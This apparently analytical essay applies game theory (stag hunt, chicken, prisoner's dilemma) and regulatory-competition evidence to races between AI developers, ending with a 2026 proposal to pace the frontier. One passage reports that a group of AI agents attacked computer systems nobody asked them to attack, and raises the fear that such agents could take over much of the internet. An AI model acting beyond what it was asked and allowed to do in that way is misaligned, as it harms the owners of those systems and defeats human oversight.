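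Researchers often judge hospitals by heart-attack deaths because these deaths are fairly common and hard to hide, and because hospitals have little chance to turn away the riskiest emergency patients (Mordoh, 2011). The measure may still miss changes in other kinds of care.

In the 1990s, NHS hospitals also competed on price. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) found in *Competition and Quality* that heart-attack death rates were higher where competition was stronger, although waiting times were shorter. The health authorities that bought care could easily see waiting times but knew much less about death rates, so hospitals had reason to shorten waits at the expense of less visible aspects of care.

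The garages and the later hospital reform had similar pricing rules but opposite results, because competition gave patients a better chance of survival and drivers a better chance of passing, which is what each group wanted. This supports Dafoe's distinction between safety that customers reward and *residual safety*, which they do not. It also fits the evidence in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* that companies under more competitive pressure tend to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Employers lose money when workers are injured, but a garage loses almost nothing by passing a polluting car.

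### The Boeing 737 MAX

Dafoe's example of commercial pressure producing excessive risk is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

Boeing developed the 737 MAX in response to competition from Airbus. In 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, which had more efficient engines than the existing 737. The next year, American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy 260 Airbus aircraft. Boeing had been considering an entirely new design but chose to put new engines on the 737, which was quicker and cheaper. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing added MCAS to compensate.

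In September 2020, after an 18-month investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX, the majority staff of the US House transportation committee named pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo as one of five main problems. The others were faulty assumptions about the design and about how pilots would react, Boeing's concealment of information, conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who did certification work on the government's behalf, and Boeing's influence over its regulator. The clearest link between competition and a safety decision concerned training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, which gave Boeing a strong reason to play down anything new in the aircraft, including the MCAS flight-control software.

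Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the first crash. These included reliance on one sensor and the lack of information about MCAS in pilots' manuals, but also a badly calibrated replacement sensor and incomplete maintenance records. They did not list rivalry, though accident investigators usually look for causes closer to the crash than a company's commercial strategy.

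Without competition from Airbus, Boeing might not have built the MAX when it did, or promised that discount. But a monopolist could also have reused an old design to save money and misjudged how quickly pilots would respond. In a race to the bottom, Airbus would also have lowered its own standards in response, and the investigations did not find that it did.

Boeing did not gain from the decision in the end. US regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, the crisis cost the company more than $20 billion, and Airbus overtook it in deliveries. But *private gain* depends on what a company expects, so a company that underestimates a danger can enter a race against its own interests. The prospect of large losses, which should have made Boeing careful, did not prevent the crashes.

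### From a £2 prize to a whole market

Of the seven premises, *private gain* has the best support here, but mainly where customers do not want a safeguard or cannot see it. There is less evidence on *trade-off*, because Fernández Domingos and Han built it into their game as an assumption. None of the experiments ran long enough to test *lasting displacement*.

The small average effect in the 45 experiments does not show that competition would have a small effect on AI companies. Most participants stood to win or lose only a few pounds, often in contests where behaving badly did not help (a flat slope, in the terms of the formal models). The slope may be steep when companies compete for most of a market. But higher stakes can also make a company more cautious, because it could be sued, damage its reputation or go out of business.

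A single reckless company may be enough to cause a disaster, so rare behaviour could matter more than the average. But a small shift in the average does not necessarily make recklessness much more common. Suppose that, without competition, one company in a hundred would do something extremely dangerous. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a shift the size of the pooled effect would raise this to about 1.25 in a hundred. Among ten companies, the chance that at least one does it would rise from just under 10 per cent to about 12 per cent.

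The effect could grow much larger if companies copy one another. Suppose two companies each respond to the other's last decision, and a company is 15 percentage points more likely to cut corners if its rival did, as in the larger estimate from the two-player race. If competition directly makes each company one point more likely to cut corners, copying eventually raises the increase to 1/(1 − 0.15), or about 1.2 points. If a rival's cutting corners added 80 points instead of 15, the increase would be five points. We can't tell from an experiment with a £2 prize which figure is closer for companies competing for a whole market. Copying can also make companies safer, because a company may copy its rival's restraint as well as its carelessness.

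## Can rivals restrain themselves without being forced?

Two companies that copy each other's caution can stay careful without a treaty or a regulator. The race-to-the-bottom argument therefore has to assume *no mutual restraint*, meaning that competitors will not reach and keep such an understanding by themselves. This premise is true in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because each company does better by cutting its tests even if it is sure that its rival will not. But companies that fear a disaster that would hurt both of them may be in a different kind of game.

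### Stag hunt and chicken

In the two developers' table, each shortened test programme cost each company 3 points in expected accident losses, whether or not the other company had shortened its tests too. Disasters may not add up so neatly. If one uncontrolled AI system would ruin both companies, the first shortened programme creates most of the danger and a second adds little. Suppose that the first costs each company 6 points and a second costs each only 1 more. With sales as before, the payoffs are:

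| | B tests fully | B shortens its tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 7, 7 | −3, 5 |
| **A shortens its tests** | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

This is a *stag hunt*, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. If B tests fully, A does better to test fully too (7 against 5). If B shortens its tests, A does better to shorten its own (0 against −3). The table therefore has two equilibria, one in which both companies test fully and one in which both shorten their tests, and both companies prefer the first. Trust now matters, because A should test fully if it thinks there is more than a 60 per cent chance that B will.

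Danger can also build up the other way. Emergency services might cope with one accident but not with two at once. If the first shortened programme costs each company 3 points and a second costs each 6 more, the payoffs are:

| | B tests fully | B shortens its tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 7, 7 | 0, 8 |
| **A shortens its tests** | 8, 0 | −2, −2 |

This game is called *chicken*, after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If B is careful, A gains by cutting corners (8 rather than 7), but if B is already cutting corners, A does better to stay careful (0 rather than −2). In equilibrium, one company is careless and the other stays careful. Each would prefer to be the careless one, so each has reason to commit to carelessness early, and if both do, they get the worst result in the table. Fear of disaster keeps one company careful, but it doesn't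 keep both at the original standard.

In all these cases, a company that shortens its tests gains 4 points of sales. Comparing that gain with the accident costs shows which game the companies are in:

| Cost to each company of the first shortened programme | Extra cost of a second | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Below 4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 4 | Below 4 | Stag hunt |
| Below 4 | Above 4 | Chicken |
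| Above 4 | Above 4 | No dilemma: each tests fully whatever the other does |

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, applies similar reasoning to two countries. Each can develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by neglecting the risks, and if either accelerates, both suffer the same harm. Suppose that arriving first is worth 100 and arriving second 20, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 per cent. Accelerating then gains that country a quarter of the 80-point difference, or 20. If the harm to each country is below 20, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 20, they are in a stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, but this follows from their assumption that a second accelerating country adds no danger.

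Rivals can sometimes restrain themselves even in a prisoner's dilemma, if each threatens to accelerate permanently as soon as the other does. Suppose the model repeats in rounds until AGI arrives, which may happen in any round. Let the shared cost be 10, and let the countries earn the same before AGI arrives whatever their pace. A country that accelerates first gains its advantage of 20 only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. It bears the cost of 10 either way, because if AGI hasn't arrived by then, both countries race until it does. Restraint can therefore last if the chance of AGI arriving within a round is below 50 per cent. If a round is the time a rival needs to notice and react, the threat works best when detection is quick and AGI is still some way off.

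### Racing and pacing

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down by themselves, as the heads of several AI companies had just urged the industry to do. Their model has four parts:

- *Capability.* At every moment, each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past progress, and the *capability frontier* is the capability of the more advanced company.
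- *Safety.* The *safety threshold* is the level of capability that researchers and institutions are ready for. It rises at a fixed speed below 1, which the companies cannot change.
- *Hazard.* There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that ends both companies' profits for good can strike at any time. The *hazard* is the rate at which such disasters arrive.
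- *Profit.* A company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

*Racing* means moving at full speed whatever happens. Under *pacing*, companies that are level at the threshold advance exactly as fast as safety does. A company that falls behind races to catch up, and the leader decides when to wait for it.

Suppose the hazard above the threshold is constant and safety advances at half of full speed. The companies discount future profits at 0.06 per period, and their profits grow by 0.04 per period when both race. They start level, at the threshold. If both pace for ever, profits grow by 0.02 per period without risk, so each company is worth 1/(0.06 − 0.02), or 25, times its current profit. If both race for ever, the hazard *h* acts like extra discounting, so each company is worth 1/(0.06 − 0.04 + *h*) times its current profit. This is also 25 at a hazard of 0.02,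 or roughly a 2 per cent chance of disaster per period. At higher hazards both companies prefer pacing. At 0.03, for example, racing makes each company worth only 20 times its current profit.

This shared preference does not guarantee that they will pace. The growth of 0.04 is the difference between two larger effects. Suppose racing raises a company's own profit by 0.10 per period and lowers its rival's by 0.06. When both slow to half speed, each gives up 0.05 of growth from its own progress but gets back 0.03 because its rival is slower too, for a net loss of 0.02. A leader that slows down against a rival that never does loses the whole 0.05. In return it gets safety until the rival catches up, which is worth the loss only if the hazard is above 0.05. A company that is level with a racing rival gains no safety by slowing down, because the rival then sets the frontier.

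The hazard therefore determines what the companies can sustain:

| Hazard per period | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | Racing only |
| From 0.02 to 0.05 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 0.05 | Pacing only |

In the middle region, the companies are in a stag hunt. Pacing becomes an equilibrium at the same level of hazard where both companies start to prefer it to racing, because each sees the other's progress immediately. A company that breaks away gains no lead, since its rival speeds up at once, and the resulting race is worth less to both than pacing. But if they are already racing, neither can end the race alone.

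When the hazard is below 0.02, the companies agree that they would rather race, so an understanding between them would not help the public. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Anyone who also counted lives would want to slow down at a lower hazard.

Restraint can also come too late. If the companies have already passed the safety threshold, a pause leaves them exposed to the hazard until safety catches up. At a hazard of 0.03, two level companies would accept a pause of up to about five periods, but both would rather race on if safety took longer to catch up. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed, the boundaries in the table would fall to 0.01 and 0.025.

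### What a rival cannot see

AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them, so a company may learn late that its rival has started racing. By then, the rival has built a lead that the slower company cannot erase. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.03, pacing holds for delays of up to about nine periods. If racing instead raises a company's own profit by 0.30 and lowers its rival's by 0.26, joint growth is still 0.04. The companies prefer pacing just as much as before, but it holds only for delays of less than two periods. Pacing therefore fails at shorter delays when a lead takes more from the other company. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research group METR, follow their internal work.

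Armstrong and colleagues found that publishing capabilities usually made a race more dangerous. The teams in their model choose only once and cannot react to what a rival does next, whereas here the ability to react makes restraint possible.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) assumes that a company that stops can never restart. In its model, danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so once both companies have stopped, they keep their profits and face no further risk. Past a certain point, a company whose rival has stopped would choose to stop too, because the extra profit would no longer justify the risk. If each company immediately sees what the other does, each knows that its rival will follow if it stops at that point, so neither goes further.

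Slow monitoring weakens this logic. When one company stops, its rival keeps advancing and endangering them both until it learns of the stop. If the news takes long enough to arrive, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. In the paper's numerical example, the news would have to take more than 15 periods on average for this to happen, while two racing companies could expect a disaster after only one. Slow monitoring is therefore a weak explanation for endless racing in that example. With faster news, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but the companies overshoot because each would still like the other to stop first. The shorter the delay, the less they overshoot.

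Distrust does more damage. Each company may suspect that its rival is of a type that will never stop. In the same example, with news taking two periods on average, the outcome depends on how likely each company thinks it is that the other is willing to stop:

- Below about 9 per cent, racing for ever is the only equilibrium.
- Between about 9 and 17 per cent, the companies may either stop immediately or race for ever.
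- Above about 17 per cent, stopping first can pay. At 50 per cent, the chance that two willing companies race for ever is at most about 4 per cent.

These thresholds are low because stopping together is worth about eight and a half times as much to the companies as racing. Better monitoring can do harm when the companies have little trust in each other. If each puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at about 8 per cent, they can still stop together as long as news of whether the other has stopped takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the news takes less than about 0.6 periods.

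The results also depend on whether a dangerous technology stays dangerous after development stops. Fudenberg and Koh show that if it does, a high but steady hazard will not end the race. Companies bear that hazard whether or not they stop, so only the danger that further development would add gives them a reason to stop.

### Racing at a loss

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes the opposite, that a shared catastrophe will not hold rivals back however terrible it is. In a simple example, an AI system is worth 50 to whichever company deploys it first and nothing to the other. It costs 10 to deploy and has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. If it is unsafe, each company loses 200. Going first is therefore worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −10, and going second is worth −0.2 × 200 = −40. Each company prefers to go first, even though it expects to lose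 10 by doing so.

Tan calls the range of prizes for which this is true the *suicide region*. In this example it runs from 12.5, below which the prize does not repay the cost of deploying, to 62.5, above which deployment is worthwhile even counting the risk. If a disaster cost each company 400, the upper limit would rise to 112.5 but the lower limit would stay the same, so a worse disaster would enlarge the region without deterring anyone.

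This result depends on Tan's assumption that if one company waits, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system. There is no case in which both wait. Adding that case, and giving each company an equal chance of being first if both go ahead, produces this table:

| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −40, −10 |
| **A deploys** | −10, −40 | −25, −25 |

This is another stag hunt. A does better to wait if it thinks B is more than 60 per cent likely to wait. If a disaster cost each company 400, a 23 per cent chance would be enough, so in this case a worse disaster makes restraint easier.

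Tan acknowledges the difference when he compares his model with that of Abraham and colleagues. They study countries deciding whether to start a race, while he assumes by default that the rival will accelerate. His model may describe a company with good evidence that its rival will go ahead regardless. But because the model assumes that mutual restraint has already failed, it cannot show that restraint will fail. Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. In the table above, however, such a disaster could slow the race by convincing both companies that the danger was greater than they had thought.

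### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Opponents of a pause often argue that each side would race whatever the other did. The commentator Hunter Ash argued this by contrasting AI with nuclear weapons. A country can build a nuclear weapon without using it, and the threat of retaliation deters an attack. But he argued that building a superintelligent AI would be the same act as "firing" it, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence could work only if the chance of disaster were well above 50 per cent.

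*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, answers him with a small model. Each side gets 0 if neither builds the AI. Winning is worth 1, losing −1 and a disaster −9, and the chance of disaster if anyone builds is 20 per cent. Building alone is then worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so a side does better to hold back if its rival does. If the rival builds, building as well is worth −1.8 and holding back −2.6. In this model the race is therefore a stag hunt, in which each side does best by making the same choice as the other.

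With these payoffs, the game remains a stag hunt as long as the chance of disaster is above 10 per cent. If a disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, any chance above 1 per cent would be enough. Ash's figure of 50 per cent would be right only if a disaster were only as bad as winning is good.

The post adds that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, so fear of defeat cannot turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. This is correct, but fear of defeat does raise how confident each side must be that its rival will hold back. At a 20 per cent chance of disaster, a side should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 44 per cent likely to do the same. If losing were as bad as the disaster, it would need to be more than 80 per cent sure.

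Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also describe the race between countries as a trust dilemma. They argue that the usual reason for racing, that superintelligent AI would bring a decisive military advantage, is equally a reason to fear the race. If winning would bring that much power, the race makes war between great powers more likely, threatens liberal democracy, and raises the risk that people lose control of the AI.

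Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, represent the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They argue that racing is worth less than its supporters think. It leaves less time for safety work, a rival that fears domination might start a preventive war, and the first country to build AGI might not be able to dominate the others anyway. If these drawbacks bring the value of racing alone below 3, the dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which each side does best to hold back if the other does. They concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible, partly because a country's decision to race makes its opponent more likely to race.

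*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also reports an argument for racing that would weaken the case for pacing. Safety researchers may need more capable systems, both to study and to help with the research. The paper assumes that the safety threshold keeps rising during a pause. If the threshold rose only when the frontier did, companies that had passed it could pause for ever without becoming any safer.

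At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh take the exchange as a sign that each company would slow down if its rivals did, as in a stag hunt. The exchange is weak evidence for this, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also gain by persuading its rivals that it was willing to stop.

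### Rivals who see the danger differently

The best reply to these arguments is that rivals may not agree about the risk. In the LessWrong model, suppose A puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent and B puts it at 5 per cent. By B's estimate, building alone is worth 0.95 − 0.45, or 0.5, so B builds whatever A does. A expects this and builds too, although it would much prefer that neither did. A would do the same if it only believed that B was this optimistic. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same risks and rewards, but acknowledge that different perceptions could change the countries' strategies.

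Disagreement becomes more likely as the number of rivals grows. If each of five companies has an independent 80 per cent chance of judging the risk high enough to hold back, all five will do so only about a third of the time.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that most of the relevant leaders already take the danger seriously enough. Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more. Hassabis has called it probably non-negligible, while Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has said only that it is not zero. But if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the risk must be at least 10 per cent for holding back to make sense, and at exactly 10 per cent a company would hold back only if it were certain that its rival would too. Leaders may also value winning more highly than the post assumes. One commenter observed that getting superintelligent AI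 quickly could let an individual live almost for ever instead of dying of old age. If a disaster were only twice as bad as winning is good, the threshold would rise to 33 per cent.

An earlier essay in Time pointed out that most people may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, but that researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care a lot. The race could therefore be a stag hunt based on the public's interests but a prisoner's dilemma based on the decision-makers' interests.

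Each company may also believe that it is the safer developer. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's company xAI. He calls the added incentive to go first a *saviour premium*. It equals the cost of a disaster multiplied by the difference between the company's confidence in its own system and its confidence in its rival's, so those who fear a disaster most can have the strongest reason to go first. Suppose that, in the example with a disaster cost of 200, each company gives its own system an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 per cent. For waiting to be the better choice, each must then be more than 71 per cent sure that the other will wait, up from 60 per cent.

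When the companies are more confident in their own systems, the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. If each company gives its own system a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 80 per cent, deploying alone is worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 200 − 10, or 15. Each would then deploy even if it were sure that the other would wait. Promises to wait would not help, because each would gain by breaking its own. But if an outside test persuaded both that neither system had more than an 80 per cent chance of being safe, each would again prefer to wait as long as it trusted the other to wait too.

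## Can a common standard be enforced?

Rivals who cannot rely on one another's promises may still keep a standard if someone forces them to. The *no enforced floor* premise is that nobody does. Governments could set a legal minimum, but they compete with each other for factories, tax revenue and military strength. If that competition weakens their rules, the minimum may not stay adequate for long. Lawyers and political scientists have argued for decades about whether this happens, mostly in the case of pollution rules.

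### States that compete for factories

A common argument for federal environmental law in the United States was that states would otherwise relax their pollution rules to attract industry. The law professor Richard Revesz challenged this in *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992), arguing that a state competing for industry is much like a company competing for customers. Suppose a factory would bring a state's residents $10 million a year in wages and taxes, but its pollution would cost them $6 million a year. Relaxing the rules to win the factory would leave them $4 million a year better off. If the pollution would cost them $12 million a year, a sensible state would let the factory go elsewhere.

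Revesz added that a federal floor might only move the competition to other areas. States that could no longer offer lax pollution rules could offer lower taxes or weaker workplace protections instead. AI companies could respond similarly. If a law required 24 weeks of testing, a company in a hurry might save money on security.

Revesz's defence of competition assumes that officials serve their residents and that the harm stays inside the state. Suppose the pollution does $12 million of damage, $5 million of it in the state downwind. The factory's home state counts only the other $7 million, so it welcomes a factory that does more harm than good. Revesz accepted that pollution crossing state lines could justify federal rules. The worst AI accidents would cross every border, so his defence does not extend to them. But a country with no rivals would also have reason to ignore harm abroad, so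 competition would not be the only cause.

The political scientist David Konisky tested the race-to-the-bottom theory in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007), using state enforcement of three federal pollution laws between 1985 and 2000. In a race to the bottom, states should ease enforcement when their rivals are laxer but not tighten it when their rivals are stricter. Konisky found that states did respond to the states they competed with for investment, but not in this one-sided way. However, federal law already set the standards, and states could vary only how hard they enforced them, so the result is only weak evidence of what they would have done without federal standards.

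Strict rules can also spread. David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) named this the *California effect*, after the state's limits on car exhaust. Federal law let California set tighter limits than the rest of the country. Carmakers built cleaner cars to keep such a large market. Congress later tightened the national limits and let other states adopt California's. Once a company has paid to meet a strict rule, it has less reason to oppose the same rule elsewhere, and may gain from it if its rivals are less prepared.

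Countries can agree on a minimum standard after a long decline, but a powerful country can then obtain an exemption, as happened with corporate tax. The average rate in rich countries fell from about 32 per cent in 2000 to below 25 per cent two decades later. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum of 15 per cent, but in 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from much of it.

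The difference depends largely on what a company must give up to escape a rule:

| What the rule applies to | How a company escapes it | What has tended to happen |
|---|---|---|
| A company's legal home or reported profits | Paperwork in another place | Charter rules loosened and tax rates fell |
| How a company makes its product | Moving the factory | No general fall, though states watch their rivals |
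| The product itself | Giving up the market | Strict rules have sometimes spread |

### Which way AI rules have moved

A country can apply a rule about the models sold there to every seller, wherever the company is based, as it can with a limit on car exhaust. A rule about how companies train models or use them internally is more like a rule about factories, which a company can avoid by moving abroad. Companies can train a model in one country and sell it in another, although large data centres are expensive to move. Laxer rules abroad are therefore a bigger problem for a country that wants to control training than for one that only wants to control sales.

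The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that sell in the EU, wherever they are based. Its duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people. In August 2026, The Next Web reported that the European Commission had gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers.

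The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the earlier example of two evenly matched companies, skipping a month of tests brought an expected net gain of about $0.7 billion. A company with a turnover of $20 billion would be fined at most $0.6 billion, so the fine would not deter it even if it were sure to be fined, though the threat of losing the European market might.

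American states have mostly added rules. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped to pass transparency laws in California and New York in 2025 and in Illinois in early 2026. This looks more like the California effect than a race to the bottom. But disclosing safety plans places little burden on a developer, so these laws don't show that states would keep a rule that slowed their companies down.

Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have withheld federal broadband money from states that regulated AI. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, but in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI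 laws in court. Cary wanted a federal minimum because he thought states were undercutting each other. Here, states were setting the minimums, and federal politicians tried to remove them because of a race between countries.

### Competition or lobbying?

A government may relax a rule because it fears a foreign rival, or because companies want it to. These motives are hard to tell apart, since companies often cite the foreign rival when they argue for looser rules. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and similar language from Google. He uses the term *Regulation Sacrifice* for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race, and thinks this belief survives because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who prefer simple stories.

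In *AI Regulation: Competition, Arbitrage & Regulatory Capture* (2025), Filippo Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold describe how governments use their rules on AI, privacy and intellectual property to favour national interests, and how companies try to shape those rules and can exploit the differences between them (*regulatory arbitrage*). They expect some countries with similar interests to agree on common rules, but think conflicting interests will make wider agreement difficult.

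Competition would be the better explanation if a government relaxed a rule soon after a rival did, even though its own companies had accepted the rule. Lobbying would be the better explanation if it also relaxed rules for companies with no foreign competitors. The American moratorium is consistent with both. The European delay could also have happened because the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. The cause matters because a treaty removes a government's reason to undercut its rivals but doesn't stop companies from lobbying for a weak treaty.

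Abiri also disputes that deregulation helps a country win. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, and concludes that no country should give up lasting protections for such a short lead. But a short lead could also justify speed, since a country that slows down may lose it within months. His evidence that rules do companies little harm is weaker. Part of it is that funding rose 15 per cent for financial firms that joined a "regulatory sandbox", where firms try out products under regulators' supervision, often with some rules relaxed. This does not show how firms fare under strict rules.

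If Abiri is right, governments that deregulate to win the race are making a mistake. They may still deregulate, because they act on what they believe about the race.

### Three conditions that could stop the competition

Over centuries, a common standard would have to restrain armies and whole economies as well as companies. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, and he names three conditions that could prevent it.

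A world government with a monopoly on force could ban practices that would otherwise give their users an advantage. Countries might create one voluntarily, but today's global institutions rely mostly on weak incentives. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it believes is building a bomb, but it cannot use force. One country might also conquer the rest after a burst of economic growth. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1 to 15 per cent, and Assadi observes that a similar acceleration could raise a country's share from 15 to 95 per cent. Even then, a much poorer country with nuclear weapons might be able to resist. A world government would also have to last, and it might use its power badly.

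Separate groups can sometimes enforce a rule on one another through strong multilateral coordination. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places and moved one spot along each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. They enforced the system themselves. Countries have done something comparable to limit CFCs, chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

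Coordination is harder when the parties can hide what they are doing, or when an agreement would strengthen one side enough for it to demand more later. Assadi considers technical remedies, such as having countries deposit money they would lose by cheating or jointly build machines to enforce a treaty. But a country might sabotage a machine it helped to build. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software for nuclear inspections that looked legitimate but could be fooled. The winning program changed how much data it compared, so an object with very little nuclear material passed as a warhead. A country could have used it to take credit for dismantling weapons that did not exist.

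If defence is much easier than attack, a group can keep an inefficient way of life without needing anyone else's agreement. Before long-distance sailing, hunter-gatherers on remote islands did not have to compete with farmers. Some writers think the distances of space could one day offer similar protection, but Assadi considers it unclear whether technology will ultimately favour defence or attack.

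He combines the conditions in a formula for the lowest probability of an evolutionary future that a person can consistently hold:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi gives no estimates of his own. The following figures are only illustrations, in per cent:

| Chance of a world government | Chance of strong coordination without one | Chance of strong defence without either | Lower bound |
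|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 50 | 21 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 0.8 |
| 95 | 10 | 10 | 4 |

In the top row, the calculation is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. The bottom row shows that even someone who is 95 per cent sure of a world government should not dismiss an evolutionary future if they doubt the alternatives to such a government. Someone who gives each condition an 80 per cent chance can nearly dismiss it. But the chance given to each later condition has to take into account why the earlier ones were not met. Countries that distrust each other too much to form a world government may also fail to keep treaties.

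The formula assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions fail. If it were only 60 per cent likely, the bound in the top row would fall from 21 to about 13 per cent. There are reasons to doubt that certainty. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which he thinks makes them less competitive, yet they have not been conquered or outgrown. He answers that this freedom may be temporary, because population growth could eventually use up the spare wealth that allows it. Competition could also happen to favour a future people would have chosen anyway.

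The true probability could also be higher than the bound, because a world government or a strong alliance might not use its power to stop the competition. The formula leaves out the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. If that chance were 10 per cent, the bound in the top row would be 19 per cent.

### The proposal to pace the frontier

A safety standard for AI companies requires much less than Assadi's conditions. It would have to bind only a small number of developers, perhaps for a few years. In September 2026, the head of one of these developers asked for such a standard.

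Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He didn't want to stop training, but he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because current models, unlike those of 2023, were advanced enough for researchers to learn from.

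His plan had three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each company gives outside experts the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
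3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. It took on little competitive risk by going first, because that step would help enforce a limit on speed but doesn't set one. The limits in the second step depended on the other companies.

Some rivals responded within a day. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, quotes Sam Altman's reply that OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier and would also admit independent evaluators. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Elon Musk agreed too, and that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. Fudenberg and Koh add Demis Hassabis to the supporters and mention an open letter in which more than 1,300 computer scientists urged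 the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. The request suggests the tools were not yet ready. Endorsing pacing required little of the leaders, and only the promise to admit evaluators committed OpenAI to anything specific.

Critics thought the plan might serve the companies that proposed it. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings from Doctorow and Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The concern is reasonable because competitors who agree to produce less can often charge more. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

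Whether pacing protects the leaders depends on how a government writes the rule. If every company had to slow by the same proportion, their ranking would stay the same. If the rule capped only the most advanced capabilities, a company that was behind could keep going at full speed until it caught up, as the follower does in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. Expensive audits could still keep out small companies, unless the rule exempted developers whose models were far below the frontier. A rule can both protect profits and reduce danger, so the public would not necessarily lose from a rule that benefits a company.

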